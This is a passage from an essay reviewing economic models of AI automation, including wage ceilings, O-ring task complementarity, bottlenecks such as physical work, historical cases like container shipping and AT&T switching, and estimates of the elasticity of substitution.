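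The cost of AI would limit pay. If chips could do an hour of an accountant's work for $30, no employer would pay an accountant more than that. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before, since they could otherwise set up an economy without AI and earn their old wages there. The argument fails if AI companies outbid them for land or energy, and even if it holds, some workers could earn less than before. In either case, workers' share of total income would approach zero, because income from computing power would keep growing while wages had a ceiling.

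He describes two ways this could happen. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and people have time to move to other work. If knowledge of how to automate a task is scarce, the people who do that task may be very well paid until a breakthrough comes. Companies then adopt the breakthrough immediately, and those people's pay can drop suddenly.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model, making some essential physical task impossible to automate. People then keep a fixed share of all income, however much computing power there is. If physical work has half the weight in production, they keep half. Their wages keep rising as output grows, but if the number of workers stays the same, output grows only half as fast as computing power. This result depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between physical and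 other work. With a lower elasticity, output would reach a ceiling until people got better at the physical task.

Bara also gives an example in which physical work can be automated but takes ten million times as much computing power as desk work. If computing power grows by 22% a year, which is very low by recent standards, AI could do all the desk work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. If it keeps doubling every seven months, as it has lately, the waits would be about two years and 15.5 years. The computing requirements are rough guesses and leave out building the robots, so neither pair of figures is a forecast. But even an enormous difference in the computing power two tasks need can mean a fairly short delay between automating them if the supply of computing power grows exponentially.

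### When AI does most of a job

Most jobs combine several tasks, and automating some of them changes how people do the others. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although millions of other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal, in which one badly done task spoils the value of the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to workers who divide a fixed amount of time among tasks, where the quality of each task multiplies that of the others.

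Suppose a lawyer has one day to draft a contract and plan the negotiation. Each part gets a score between zero and one, and the value of the whole is the two scores multiplied together. If she spends half the day on each part, she scores 0.6 on both, so the whole is worth 0.36. If an AI drafts the contract instead and scores 0.5, she can spend the whole day on planning and score 0.9, which raises the total to 0.45. The client gets a better result even though the AI is worse at drafting than she is. If the AI later improves to 0.9, the total rises to 0.81, and her day of planning is worth more although she is no better at it.

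Gans and Goldfarb therefore find that workers' income can rise while AI takes over parts of their jobs. They also find that a company may profit from automating several tasks together even when automating any one of them would be unprofitable, so adoption can come in jumps. For the economy as a whole, the theory suggests that the remaining human tasks would change, because people would have more time to do them well.

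Workers who do the remaining tasks will not necessarily earn more. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses Amodei's remark that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If AI did 90% of the work on each legal case, a lawyer could handle ten times as many. The same number of lawyers would stay busy only if clients brought ten times as many cases or the lawyers spent longer on each. Pay also depends on which tasks are automated. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, fewer people qualify for the harder work that remains, and their pay may rise. If the software does the difficult part instead, more people can do the rest, and pay may fall.

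Radiologists are a popular example of the happier outcome. Jones notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. They do much besides reading scans, such as advising other doctors. But demand for scans might have raised their pay even without AI, and the theory predicts that their pay will fall if AI comes to do the whole job. A designer-level AI that learned medicine might leave radiologists with only the tasks that patients or the law reserved for them.

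### Routing round a slow task

The discussion so far has assumed that the slow task stays slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks generally, whereas in practice the most expensive bottlenecks would attract the most effort. People might speed up the slow task or make it unnecessary by changing the product, the method or the rule that requires it.

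People can sometimes avoid a task that is hard to automate by changing the product, the method or the rules. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, which made music a favourite example of the cost disease. But a recording, which is a different product, lets millions of people hear one performance. Dockers used to load sacks and crates of every shape by hand, a task that would still be hard for a robot. From 1956, shipping companies put the goods in identical steel boxes that a simple crane could lift. By one estimate, the cost of loading a ton fell from $5.83 to 16 cents. In Britain, a law of 1865 required somebody to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle. Nobody automated that job, because Parliament abolished the requirement for light vehicles in 1896.

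Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth if they had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with existing machines improving at their actual pace. They treat a new method as another way of doing an old task, as when farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and then with a tractor.

Adopting automation can take decades after the technology exists. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T, whose telephone operators connected calls by hand. Inventors had built automatic switches by the early 1890s, but AT&T began installing them widely only around 1920 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. The operators' work was connected with nearly every other part of the business, so the company had to change much else too. Automatic switching was also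 profitable only in larger markets at first. Better inventors could have shortened the delay after the 1890s only slightly.

House-building has been harder to automate. After the Second World War, the American company Lustron used large government loans to try to make houses in a factory. It sold about 2,500 and went bankrupt in 1950. Most builders still assemble houses on site, and the ground, weather and local rules differ from one site to the next.

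A designer-level AI could look for ways around all the bottlenecks at once, and could plan the changes that took AT&T's managers decades. It would be most useful where customers care only about the result and the new method disrupts little else. It would help less where the change required replacing equipment across a whole country, or where the people who benefited from a rule could block its repeal.

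Karnofsky's small set of activities would bypass most of the economy, but each activity has its own bottlenecks. The most advanced chips need machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and a mine needs land and usually a permit. His argument is still stronger than the formula for output suggests, because a thousandfold increase in energy and computing power could completely change warfare or science even if it barely changed the price of a haircut and average incomes only tripled.

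Much depends on how soon robots can do physical work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that they will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios that the post discusses, growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the bottlenecks are no longer human labour. I disagree, because a shortage of energy would also limit output. But robots could build more power stations, whereas the number of adults can't be increased quickly. The 2030 date is less convincing, because it assumes that AI's rapid gains at desk work will carry over to physical tasks, where training data are much scarcer.

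*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects a century's worth of new technology in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the paper estimates that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year. This is a strong argument where progress is limited by thinking, but a weaker one where it is limited by slow experiments, as the paper acknowledges.

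### What economists have measured

No one has measured the elasticity between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't. Economists have mostly measured how easily companies replace workers with machines and buildings. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of such studies, which puts the elasticity at about 0.3, and two recent papers that estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these, because companies can also respond to expensive labour by automating another task.

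Their other evidence is that the share of American business income going to owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. The share should have risen if the elasticity were above one, so the fall supports a value below one for the computers of that period. But those computers could not take over whole jobs, as a designer-level AI could.

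The measurement of past automation is weaker. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. By this count, businesses have automated about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, automating half of them would take 35 years. If the true rate was half as high, most of the evidence that machines have improved much faster than people disappears.

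Other ways of estimating the elasticity give very different answers. Matthew Barnett used the sudden move to remote work during the Covid pandemic to judge how well remote work can replace in-person work. *Comment on Barnett 2025* gives his optimistic value as 10, at which a thousandfold increase in remote workers would raise output 300-fold, and his pessimistic value as 0.5, at which output would rise between 1.5-fold and 3-fold. The pandemic is weak evidence for the larger figure, because it showed that many office workers could do the same job from home, but not that adding remote workers could make up for a lack of in-person workers such as nurses.

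All these estimates are based on fairly small changes. A company that pays 10% more for labour may buy a few more machines, but it does not redesign its product, as it might if thinking became almost free. An economy with decades to change its products, methods and rules can probably replace scarce tasks more easily than the usual estimates imply. The low estimates are a better guide over a year or two, while the old equipment and laws are still in place.
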